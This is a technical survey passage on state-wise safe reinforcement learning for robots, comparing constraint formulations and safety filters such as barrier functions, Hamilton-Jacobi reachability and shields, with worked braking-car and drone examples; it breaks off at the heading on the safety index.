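# State-wise safe reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and locomotion benchmarks

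## What it means to be safe at every step

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules the agent must follow while it collects that reward. State-wise safe reinforcement learning is a strict form in which the rules apply at every time step, so a long stretch of good behaviour cannot make up for one breach. Most of the research uses simulated robots that walk, drive or swim while avoiding hazards or staying under a speed limit.

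Many real rules must hold at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists robot motors that can be ruined by a single excess of torque, and drones that must stay inside an altitude corridor. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) adds a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface; following that rule only on average would still mean some broken glasses.

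Safe reinforcement learning tracks safety as a number separate from the reward, with its own limit. If each breach only subtracted a penalty from the reward, the agent might still choose a breach that gained more reward than the penalty took away. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should never pass too close to a pedestrian to save travel time.

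### Reward, cost and two kinds of limit

The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$ (for a walking robot, its joint angles, speeds and sensor readings), actions $a$ (the torques on its joints), probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each transition. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; in practice it is usually a neural network. Running the policy through one episode, with steps numbered 0 to $H$, produces a trajectory, and the policy's return is its expected total reward:

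$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The expectation averages over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment.

Safety enters through the cost $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, a second number that the environment returns at each step to measure how badly the agent is breaking a rule. It could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or the speed in excess of some limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the formalism that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit $d$:

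$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

A state-wise constrained Markov decision process (SCMDP) replaces the limit on the total with a limit $w$ on each step:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\ \text{ for every } t$$

With several rules there are several costs, each with its own limit, and nothing else changes.

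The CMDP became the standard largely because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that its constraint has the same form as the return, so the tools that estimate and improve total reward also work on total cost. But an optimal agent in a CMDP can sometimes be reckless, as long as it is careful often enough to keep total cost within the limits. Altman showed that the best policy in a finite CMDP may have to choose its actions at random, and Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this is because a mixture of actions can use up the limits exactly.

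### How a policy can keep the budget and break the limit

Suppose a delivery robot's cost at each step is its speed above walking pace, in kilometres per hour. An episode has ten steps, the step limit is $w=1$, and the undiscounted budget for the episode is $d=10$. A policy that exceeds walking pace by 1 km/h at every step has a total cost of 10 and satisfies both constraints. A second policy keeps to walking pace for nine steps and exceeds it by 8 km/h at the remaining one. Its total cost is only 8, so it is safer by the CMDP's measure, although its cost at that one step is eight times the step limit.

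The expectation loosens the constraint in a second way. Suppose a third policy obeys the speed limit in nine episodes out of ten and exceeds it by 8 km/h throughout the tenth. That episode has a total cost of 80, but the expected total is again 8. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) object to the CMDP in *Safe Score Matching* because even the optimal policy can meet the constraint while individual trajectories violate it.

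In the other direction there is no such gap. If the cost at every step is at most $w$, its expected value at every step is at most $w$ as well, and adding up the discounted steps gives

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[C_t]\ \le\ w\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\ =\ w\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $C_t$ is short for the cost at step $t$. Every policy that is feasible for the SCMDP is therefore feasible for a CMDP with $d$ set to the right-hand side. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this to argue that state-wise constraints are the stronger kind. For the delivery robot with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound comes to 9.56. Discounting also makes late violations slightly cheaper: a burst of 10 km/h breaks this budget at the first step, but at the last step it counts as only 9.14 and fits.

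One can still write an episode budget as a step-by-step rule if the limit can change from step to step. Wachi and colleagues define the remaining budget, which starts at $d$ and shrinks with each cost the agent incurs, and require that no step cost more than what remains. If costs are never negative, this constraint is equivalent to the original budget. For example, a robot that has used 8 of its 10 units may incur a cost of at most 2 on the next step. A CMDP with a positive budget cannot express a fixed limit that applies regardless of the agent's earlier behavior, such as a speed limit or a safe distance.

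### Three promises under one name

The term "state-wise safety" refers to different guarantees in different papers. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues define the SCMDP with a hard constraint that every transition the policy can produce must have a cost of at most $w$. Wachi and colleagues require $\Pr[C_t\le w]=1$ for every $t$, which differs only in allowing violations that have probability zero.

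The paper on State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), from the same Carnegie Mellon group in the same year, uses the name SCMDP for a weaker condition, $\mathbb{E}[C_t]\le w$. To make training tractable, Zhao, Chen and colleagues then limit the expected highest cost of an episode, which they compute using a maximum Markov decision process (MMDP). This is somewhat stricter than limiting the expected cost of each step, because the expected maximum is never smaller than the largest expected cost, but it is still an average over episodes. If the delivery robot exceeds the speed limit by 8 km/h at one fixed step in a tenth of its episodes, and otherwise keeps to walking pace, its expected cost at that step and its expected highest cost are both 0.8. It therefore satisfies both conditions whenever $w$ is at least 0.8, despite breaking the rule in a tenth of its episodes.

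A third version, from the 2024 paper on Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), puts a probability on the highest cost of the episode:

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{t} C_t\le w\Big]\ge p$$

With $p=0.95$, the robot above fails this condition because only 90% of its episodes are free of violations. Zhao, Li and colleagues, many of whom also worked on SCPO, introduced the condition to fix a weakness in that method. They argue that SCPO ignores the variance of the highest cost, so it can leave a non-trivial rate of violations when the costs have a long tail.

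This probability covers a whole episode, which matters because small risks at each step accumulate. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of a breach at each step, and the chances are independent, 63% of its 1,000-step episodes contain at least one breach.

A CMDP can provide this third kind of guarantee. Let the cost be 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted limit of $d=0.05$ guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. For example, a policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred, but then stays in danger for twenty steps, has an expected count of 0.2. It exceeds the limit even though 99% of its episodes are safe throughout.

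Zhao, Li and colleagues call the hard version impractical in a random environment, because the cost at each step may have an unbounded distribution. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, nevertheless require the probability of catastrophic failure to be exactly zero. The two groups differ mostly in what they assume about the noise. Oh and colleagues assume, as engineers often do, that disturbances are unknown but bounded. If wind gusts have a maximum strength, for example, some actions may be certain to keep a drone inside its corridor, but no action is if gusts can have any strength. Certainty therefore requires knowledge of the worst possible disturbance, which a method that learns only from samples does not have.

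### When the limit is zero

The budget and the step limit are equivalent in one case, when the cost is never negative and both limits are zero. The discounted total cost of an episode is then a sum of non-negative terms. If that total were positive with any probability above zero, its expected value would be positive and exceed the budget $d=0$. A policy that meets the budget therefore has a total cost of zero with probability one, so every step costs zero with probability one. Conversely, a policy whose every step costs zero has an expected total of zero. The CMDP with $d=0$ and the SCMDP with $w=0$ therefore allow the same policies.

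The hard and expectation versions are also equivalent here, by the same argument applied to a single step. The high-probability version differs from them unless $p=1$. The equivalence requires both nonnegative costs and a zero budget, because negative costs would let a good step offset a bad one, and a positive budget would again allow some cost.

This exception is broad, because any step limit becomes a limit of zero if the cost counts only the excess, $\max(C_t-w,0)$. Li and colleagues construct their cost this way, from a function of the state that is positive exactly when the rule is broken. The delivery robot's single burst of 8 km/h gives an excess of 7 at one step, so a budget of zero rules the policy out. The weakness of the usual CMDP is therefore its positive budget, not the summing of costs over steps.

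Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, base a training method on this equivalence because it lets them apply ordinary CMDP techniques to a hard constraint. They also use it to criticise the common practice of allowing a positive total, such as 25 per episode on the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. In their view, this treats part of the problem definition as a tuning parameter, when even one catastrophe is unacceptable. Their argument is persuasive for collisions but less so for wear or battery use, for which they themselves accept a positive limit.

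The equivalence does not make a zero-cost policy easy to find. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, every competing method had a cost limit of zero. On the task in which a simple point-shaped robot must reach goals among many hazards, their own method completed 68% of episodes without a violation. The safest competitor reached 88%, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from costs too rare to learn from and noisy estimates from limited samples.

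### Safe now and already doomed

So far, "safe" has meant that the cost at this step is within the limit. An agent that checks nothing else will sooner or later get into trouble. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates this with a robot driving toward a wall. At distance $x$ and speed $v$, with a maximum braking deceleration $b$, the robot can stop in time only if

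$$x\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A robot moving at 4 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. When it is 3 metres from an obstacle, its cost is still zero because it is touching nothing, but no action can prevent the crash. The cost becomes positive only on impact, about a second later.

Control theorists distinguish the states that satisfy a constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the agent can keep satisfying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls these the constraint set and the safe set. The distinction matters in practice because a controller that only avoids failure states one step at a time can reach a state where it can no longer satisfy its constraint, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) notes.

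A method needs a forward-invariant safe set, meaning a set of safe states in which the agent always has at least one action that is certain to keep it in the set. If the agent starts in the set and takes only such actions, it never leaves, so the method can ensure safety at every future step by checking only the next one. If there are bounded disturbances, the action must keep the agent in the set under every possible disturbance, which makes the set smaller.

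The largest set of this kind has a name of its own, the viability kernel. One way to describe it, which Li and colleagues use, is through the worst future violation. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ breaks the rule, and define

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

A state belongs to the kernel exactly when $V^*(s)\le 0$, meaning that some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step. (This assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state.) Computing this set exactly is hard for a system as complex as a walking robot. Li and colleagues estimate $V^*$ from data the agent collects, without a model of the robot's dynamics, but the resulting set is approximate and carries no guarantee. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker, finite-horizon criterion, under which a state is unviable if failure within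 a given number of steps is unavoidable with high probability.

The size of the invariant set also matters, because a robot confined to a small one, such as a set in which it never moves faster than a crawl, is safe but nearly useless. From a state outside the largest invariant set, no policy can satisfy the state-wise constraint. Oh and colleagues therefore assume that every episode starts inside this set. Li and colleagues change the objective for states outside it, so that the agent tries to minimize the worst violation.

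### Filter the actions or train the policy, during training or after it

The methods differ in how they make actions safe and when safety has to hold. Some use a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if it is unsafe. Others train the policy until its own actions are safe and send those actions directly to the motors. Safety during training requires every policy used while learning to satisfy the constraint, while safety after convergence requires this only of the final policy.

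Zhao and colleagues organized their 2023 survey by both choices, calling agents with a filter "hierarchical" and those without one "end-to-end". They classify the survey's 18 methods as follows.

| | Filter on top of the policy | Policy trained to be safe by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after convergence | 4 methods, mostly with a safety critic, a learned estimate of future cost | 3 methods, with Lagrange multipliers (adjustable weights on the cost) or a specially designed cost |
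| Safety during training | 8 methods, which check actions against known equations, a simulator or a model learned from data | 3 methods, which expand cautiously from a policy or region known to be safe |

The choices are not independent. Eight of the eleven methods for safety during training are filters, because a filter can work from the first step, before the policy has learned anything, as long as someone has given the filter the knowledge it needs.

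Oh and colleagues make the strongest case for filtering. They prove that if a filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest invariant safe set, the best policy trained under that filter earns as much as the best safe policy. The learning algorithm can therefore ignore safety and optimize only performance. State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) argues against filters that use a learned safety critic, because they let violations through whenever the critic is wrong, and several add further error by replacing the critic with a linear approximation. SCPO therefore trains the policy without a monitor. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the proof assumes a perfect filter whereas SCPO criticizes learned ones, and the remaining disagreement is about how often the safe set will be known.

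Safety matters during training when an agent learns on real equipment or real people, because its mistakes can do real harm. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even the first attempts must be safe. But safety during training requires prior knowledge. The SCPO paper states that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without a model of the dynamics. It is hard to see how one could, because an agent that knows nothing about an action can only find out that it is dangerous by trying it.

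Wagner and colleagues argue for safety after convergence because training can be done in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Zhao and colleagues add that methods with this aim need fewer assumptions and are easier to apply to complicated robots, and that an agent free to visit unsafe states explores more and may find better policies. However, these methods usually give up the formal guarantee. Wagner and colleagues trained their policies without a filter and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

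## Blocking unsafe actions with a known model: barrier functions, reachability and shields

Engineers who know a robot's dynamics can prove that it will stay safe before it has learned anything. If the robot starts in a forward-invariant safe set and a filter replaces any action that would take it outside the set, it never leaves. This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or halfway through an update, and the engineers can change the learning algorithm without redoing the proof.

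Penalties do not offer comparable protection. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out that an agent trained with penalties may still choose an unsafe action, even when it acts on its best knowledge. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* makes the same objection to building safety into the reward and recommends filtering the actions instead.

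The hard parts are finding the invariant set and knowing the dynamics well enough to trust that set. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle both.

### A braking car, worked by hand

A car drives at 10 m/s toward a wall 12 m away. It can brake at 5 m/s² and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. Its stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/10$, so it is safe while its distance $x$ from the wall is at least that. The difference between the two is its safety margin:

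$$B=x-\frac{v^2}{10}$$

The margin starts at 2 m. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². After 0.1 s the car would be 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, and would need 10.40 m to stop. The margin would still be positive, so the filter allows the action.

The policy then proposes 2 m/s² again. This time the car would end up 9.96 m from the wall and need 10.82 m to stop. It would hit nothing during this step, but it could no longer avoid the wall. The filter therefore looks for the highest acceleration $a$ that leaves a margin of at least zero:

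$$10.99-1.02-0.005a\ \ge\ \frac{(10.2+0.1a)^2}{10}$$

The two sides are equal at about $a=-2.1$, so the car brakes gently instead of speeding up. Its margin is now zero. Full braking keeps it there, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, but any weaker braking would make it negative. From here on the filter allows only full braking, and the car stops at the wall.

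The filter's safety also depends heavily on the model. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the filter still allows the same first two actions, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

### Barrier functions and the nearest safe action

The margin $B$ is an example of a barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of decrease the filter limits. In discrete time the limit is

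$$B(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,B(s_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\eta=1$ the next margin only has to be non-negative, which is the rule the car has just followed. A smaller $\eta$ makes the filter act earlier. If the policy keeps proposing 2 m/s², the two settings produce the following actions:

| Time | Margin, $\eta=1$ | Action, $\eta=1$ | Margin, $\eta=0.5$ | Action, $\eta=0.5$ |
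|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.00 m | +2.0 m/s² | 2.00 m | 0.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 0.59 m | −2.1 m/s² | 1.00 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 0.00 m | −5.0 m/s² | 0.50 m | −3.7 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 0.00 m | −5.0 m/s² | 0.25 m | −4.3 m/s² |

The car with $\eta=0.5$ brakes more smoothly and keeps some safety margin, but it is also blocked from a harmless acceleration.

Most of the theory uses continuous time, where the condition is on the derivative of $B$. Suppose the dynamics have the form $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)a$, so that the action enters linearly, as motor torques and accelerations usually do. The filter then solves

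$$\min_a\ \|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)a\big)+\alpha B(s)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $\alpha>0$ has the same role as $\eta$. The objective is the squared distance from the proposed action and the constraint is linear in $a$, so this is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve at every control step. For the car, the constraint is $a\le 5\alpha B/v-5$. It hardly restricts the action far from the wall, and it requires full braking when the margin is zero. A robot with several motors has many safe actions, and the programme picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal.

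A valid barrier function must leave at least one admissible action in every state of the safe set. A function that is positive in safe states may not meet this requirement. The distance to the wall, for example, stays positive even when the car can no longer stop. For most robots, nobody can write down a valid barrier function by inspection.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, designed a safety filter for a car that must avoid a round obstacle. They modelled the car as a bicycle with a limited steering angle and proposed a family of candidate barrier functions that require more distance the more directly the car faces the obstacle. With the settings in their experiments, the car must stay at least 4 m from the obstacle's centre when it points away and 7.7 m when it points straight at it. One algorithm verifies that a candidate leaves a safe steering angle in every orientation.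 A second builds a small neural network that passes safe angles through and replaces unsafe ones. The barrier function does not depend on speed, so the filter can change only the car's steering.

Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in the driving simulator CARLA, with stationary pedestrians as obstacles and 200 test episodes for each configuration. A policy trained without obstacles collided in 99.5% of episodes without the filter and 0.5% with it. For a policy trained among obstacles, the filter reduced the collision rate from 8.5% to zero. They attribute the few remaining collisions, including three during training, to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's more detailed car.

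The filter also made the car hit the curb more often, which the proof did not rule out because it covered only pedestrians. After the same amount of training, the policy trained with the filter hit the curb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the policy trained without it, because steering away from a pedestrian often means steering toward the roadside.

### RL-CBF: learning the part of the dynamics that is missing

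Few robots match their equations exactly. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown remainder $d$:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+g(s_t)a_t+d(s_t)$$

Their method, RL-CBF, estimates $d$ with a Gaussian process, a regression technique that returns both a best guess $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state. The standard deviation is small where the robot has already collected data and large elsewhere. For a linear barrier function $B(s)=p^\top s+q$, the filter looks for the smallest correction $\Delta$ to the policy's action that satisfies

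$$p^\top\big(f+g\,(a_{\text{policy}}+\Delta)+\mu\big)-k\,|p|^\top\sigma+q\ \ge\ (1-\eta)B(s)-\epsilon$$

with $f$, $g$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ all evaluated at the current state. The term with $k$ assumes that the unknown dynamics are as unfavourable as the data plausibly allow. As data accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks and the filter becomes less cautious.

The slack $\epsilon$ covers cases where the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition. The programme penalises it with a weight of around $10^{12}$, so the filter uses it only when no available action satisfies the condition without it. If $\epsilon$ never exceeds some value $\epsilon_{\max}$, the robot stays in the slightly larger set where $B\ge-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$, because when $B=-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$ and $\epsilon=\epsilon_{\max}$, the right-hand side of the condition also equals $-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$.

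Cheng and colleagues state the guarantee that the robot stays in the set with probability $1-\delta$. With $k=2$, the band around $\mu$ contains the true value with 95% probability at a single state. But safety over an episode requires the band to contain the true value at every state the robot visits, so a long episode needs a wider band.

RL-CBF also learns from the filter's corrections, whereas an ordinary filter corrects an action without changing the policy. Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to reproduce the earlier corrections and add its output to the policy's, so that learning continues from the actions the robot actually took.

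One of the method's two simulated tests was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training, and by the end the filter had stopped intervening. Two standard learning algorithms without the filter severely violated the limit. The test was easy, though, because at the edge of the safe region the motor could push more than three times as hard as gravity, so recovery was nearly always possible.

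In the other task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. Its model left out drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. The filtered agents never came closer than 2 m, whereas almost every trial without the filter had collisions, even late in training.

Cheng and colleagues claim that RL-CBF keeps the system safe throughout training, but the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists it among the methods for safety after convergence. Zhao and colleagues object that the guarantee relies on a known model in which the action enters linearly and on a Gaussian process whose uncertainty is accurate, and that this limits its use on complicated robots. Cheng and colleagues describe another assumption as significant, namely that someone must supply a valid safe set, which is difficult to compute.

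### Computing the safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the robot safe, and a disturbance such as wind or model error, which does its worst within known bounds. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from the nearest violation, negative once the rule is broken. The value of the game is

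$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{\text{disturbances}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

This is the closest the robot will ever come to a violation if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. The sign is the reverse of the worst-violation function $V^*$, so safe states now have $V\ge 0$. These states form the largest set in which the controller can keep the robot whatever the disturbance does.

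For the braking car, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall. The car's best action is to brake fully, which stops it at a distance of $x-v^2/10$ from the wall. The value function therefore equals the margin $B$. Reachability theory gives a way to derive a valid barrier function when one is hard to guess.

In general one finds $V$ by solving a differential equation backward from a final time $T$:

$$\min\Big\{\ell(s)-V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_a\min_d\ \nabla V\cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(s,T)=\ell(s)$$

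The discrete-time version is easier to read:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a\min_d V_k(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. At the start, $V_0=\ell$ covers only the present moment. Each pass looks one step further ahead, and a state's value falls if every action can lead to somewhere worse. Once another pass changes nothing, the values hold for all future time.

The method's main weakness is that the computer has to store and update $V$ at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points along each axis, the two-dimensional car problem needs 10,000 values. Six dimensions need $10^{12}$, about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has roughly 36 dimensions, counting the position, orientation and velocities of its body, so its grid would have $10^{72}$ points. A faster computer does not help, because each added dimension multiplies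 the work by 100. The alternative for such robots is to estimate $V$ from data, as Li and colleagues do, but without a guarantee.

Even where computing $V$ on a grid is feasible, the values are approximate. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, warn that the guarantee is only as good as the numerical computation. They fit a Gaussian process to the error in $V$, use its confidence to decide when a safety controller should take over, and test the approach on a pursuit game.

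### A drone that learns to fly without hitting the floor

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) applies reachability to real quadrotor drones. While $V(s)>0$, the learning policy's actions go through unchanged. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter takes over with the action that raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance. A barrier filter would make the smallest sufficient correction, but Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest one because it leaves more room for error in the model.

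They kept the grid small by treating only vertical flight, so the state was the drone's altitude and vertical speed. A separate onboard controller handled everything else. The drone had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

In their first experiment the drone never crashed, even though it started in mid-air with all the policy's weights at zero, which meant no thrust. It fell to the edge of the safe set, where the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. It hovered there for some time, with brief and mostly unsuccessful attempts to fly. After about 40 seconds it managed to climb, and after 60 it was roughly following a reference path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor.

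That flight used a fixed, cautious bound on the unknown forces, $\pm1.5$ m/s². A wide bound shrinks the safe set and restricts the policy, but a bound that is too narrow voids the guarantee. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the forces with a Gaussian process, use its 95% interval as the new bound at each state, and recompute the safe set during flight. In their second experiment, the first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a set that was too permissive. A further check saved the drone by comparing the measured forces with the bound and handing control to the filter when they came too close to its edge. An update with 20 seconds of data gave a more accurate set, and these interventions stopped.

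The check relies on the fact that, for any level $\alpha\ge0$, the controller can keep the system inside the set of states with $V\ge\alpha$. A trajectory can leave that set only through its boundary, so the force bound needs to be correct only there. If the drone detects early that the model is failing near the floor, it can retreat to a higher level of $V$ where the model still holds.

The last experiment tested this with a fan on the ground that was not included in the model and was switched on after about 45 seconds of flight. With the check, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow near the floor, whereas the same drone with the same safe set but no check hit the ground repeatedly. This result is encouraging, but the theory did not ensure it, because the check had only a local guarantee in this setting.

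### Checking a whole plan

A robot standing still among fixed obstacles is safe, so a plan that brings it to a stop without hitting anything keeps it safe indefinitely. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao et al., 2020) builds its filter on this idea, which avoids computing the invariant set in advance. The policy chooses the parameters of a short trajectory, such as a target speed and heading, rather than individual motor commands. Before training, RTS computes a forward reachable set, which contains every position the robot could occupy while following each possible trajectory, with an allowance for tracking error.

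At run time, the filter checks whether the part of this set for the chosen trajectory overlaps an obstacle. If it does, the filter searches for a safe trajectory to replace it. If it finds none in time, the robot carries out the stop at the end of its last approved plan, which serves as a safe fallback for each new plan.

This method scales to more state dimensions than grid-based computation, and Shao and colleagues applied it in simulation to a drone with a 12-dimensional state. It scales because the reachable set is computed for a simpler planning model, and an allowance for tracking error covers the difference between that model and the drone's full dynamics. They estimated the tracking error by sampling, so their safety theorem holds only if the samples captured the worst case. They considered only stationary obstacles.

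In moving traffic, a safety filter must predict where other vehicles could go. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes every position that other cars could occupy while obeying traffic rules, and its filter avoids all of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover drivers who break the rules. In 2,000 recorded and constructed traffic scenarios, the learned driver caused 10 collisions without the filter and none with it. It also reached its goal slightly more often with the filter, in 96.25% of scenarios against 95.35%, and the filter's computation took 0.043 seconds. This suggests that provable safety need not make a robot overly cautious, as is commonly feared, though the unfiltered driver was already fairly safe.

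More recent work has moved these computations onto the robot's own hardware. *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger et al., 2025) uses reachability analysis to choose intermediate goals for a learned quadcopter policy and to check its actions. The system ran on an embedded computer in an environment new to the policy. It navigated at least 1.7 times as fast as a leading alternative while staying safe and meeting its real-time deadlines.

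### Shields: safety as a finite game

Some rules concern the order of events rather than distances. For example, no single state shows whether a controller has obeyed the rule "Once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds." In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). A shield is a safety filter that a computer derives from such a specification and a formal model.

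Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. For closing the valve, that last rule reads

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

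In words: whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

To build the shield, a program translates the specification into a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that keeps track of the rules. It combines this with a second automaton, the abstraction, which roughly describes how the tank can behave, to form a game with 602 states. At each turn the environment chooses an observation, such as a new water level, and the controller then chooses an action. The program discards the states that violate the specification, then repeatedly discards those from which the environment can force a violation, until there are none left to discard. From any remaining state, the controller can avoid violations indefinitely. This is the same backward calculation as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that each state gets a yes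 or no instead of a distance.

The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of these winning states. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the three-second rule, though the specification doesn't state it, because an open valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again. Similarly, the valve must not close below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 before it reopens. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation.

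A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice afterward and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second approach also works for a trained policy that was not designed for a shield. The agent can submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. When the shield overrides a choice, the designer must decide whether to penalize the agent for the rejected action or give it the reward earned by the replacement. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

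Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shields for the tank, grids and car took about two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Most shielded agents also learned faster. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same.

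Seaquest shows an advantage of shields over grids. The agent learned from screen images, which have far too many possible values for any exact method, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had collected. A shield's size depends on what the rules refer to, so a simple rule can have a small shield even if the task is complicated. This helps less with a walking robot that must not fall over, because nearly every joint affects whether it falls.

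The guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The abstraction excludes an inflow of 3 litres per second, so if water once entered the tank at that rate, the game would count as won for the controller and the guarantee would no longer apply. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing an approximate model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that one is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state.

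A shield that considers every possible event can also be too strict. If any other driver might swerve at any moment, no action on a road is certain to be safe, and the game has no winning states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore uses a model with probabilities. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a violation is after each action, and the shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. The agent always has at least one allowed action, but safety is no longer certain, and the small risks the shield permits at each step can add up over an episode.

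## The safe set algorithm and its use with a simulator

Filters based on barrier functions and reachability need equations of motion. Changliu Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University argues that safety can be proved without them. Their filter needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action, plus a few physical limits such as the robot's top speed and maximum braking.

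The approach builds on the safe set algorithm, which Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014 for robots that work near people. Their version required equations. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement for robots that move in a plane and must avoid obstacles.

### The safety index

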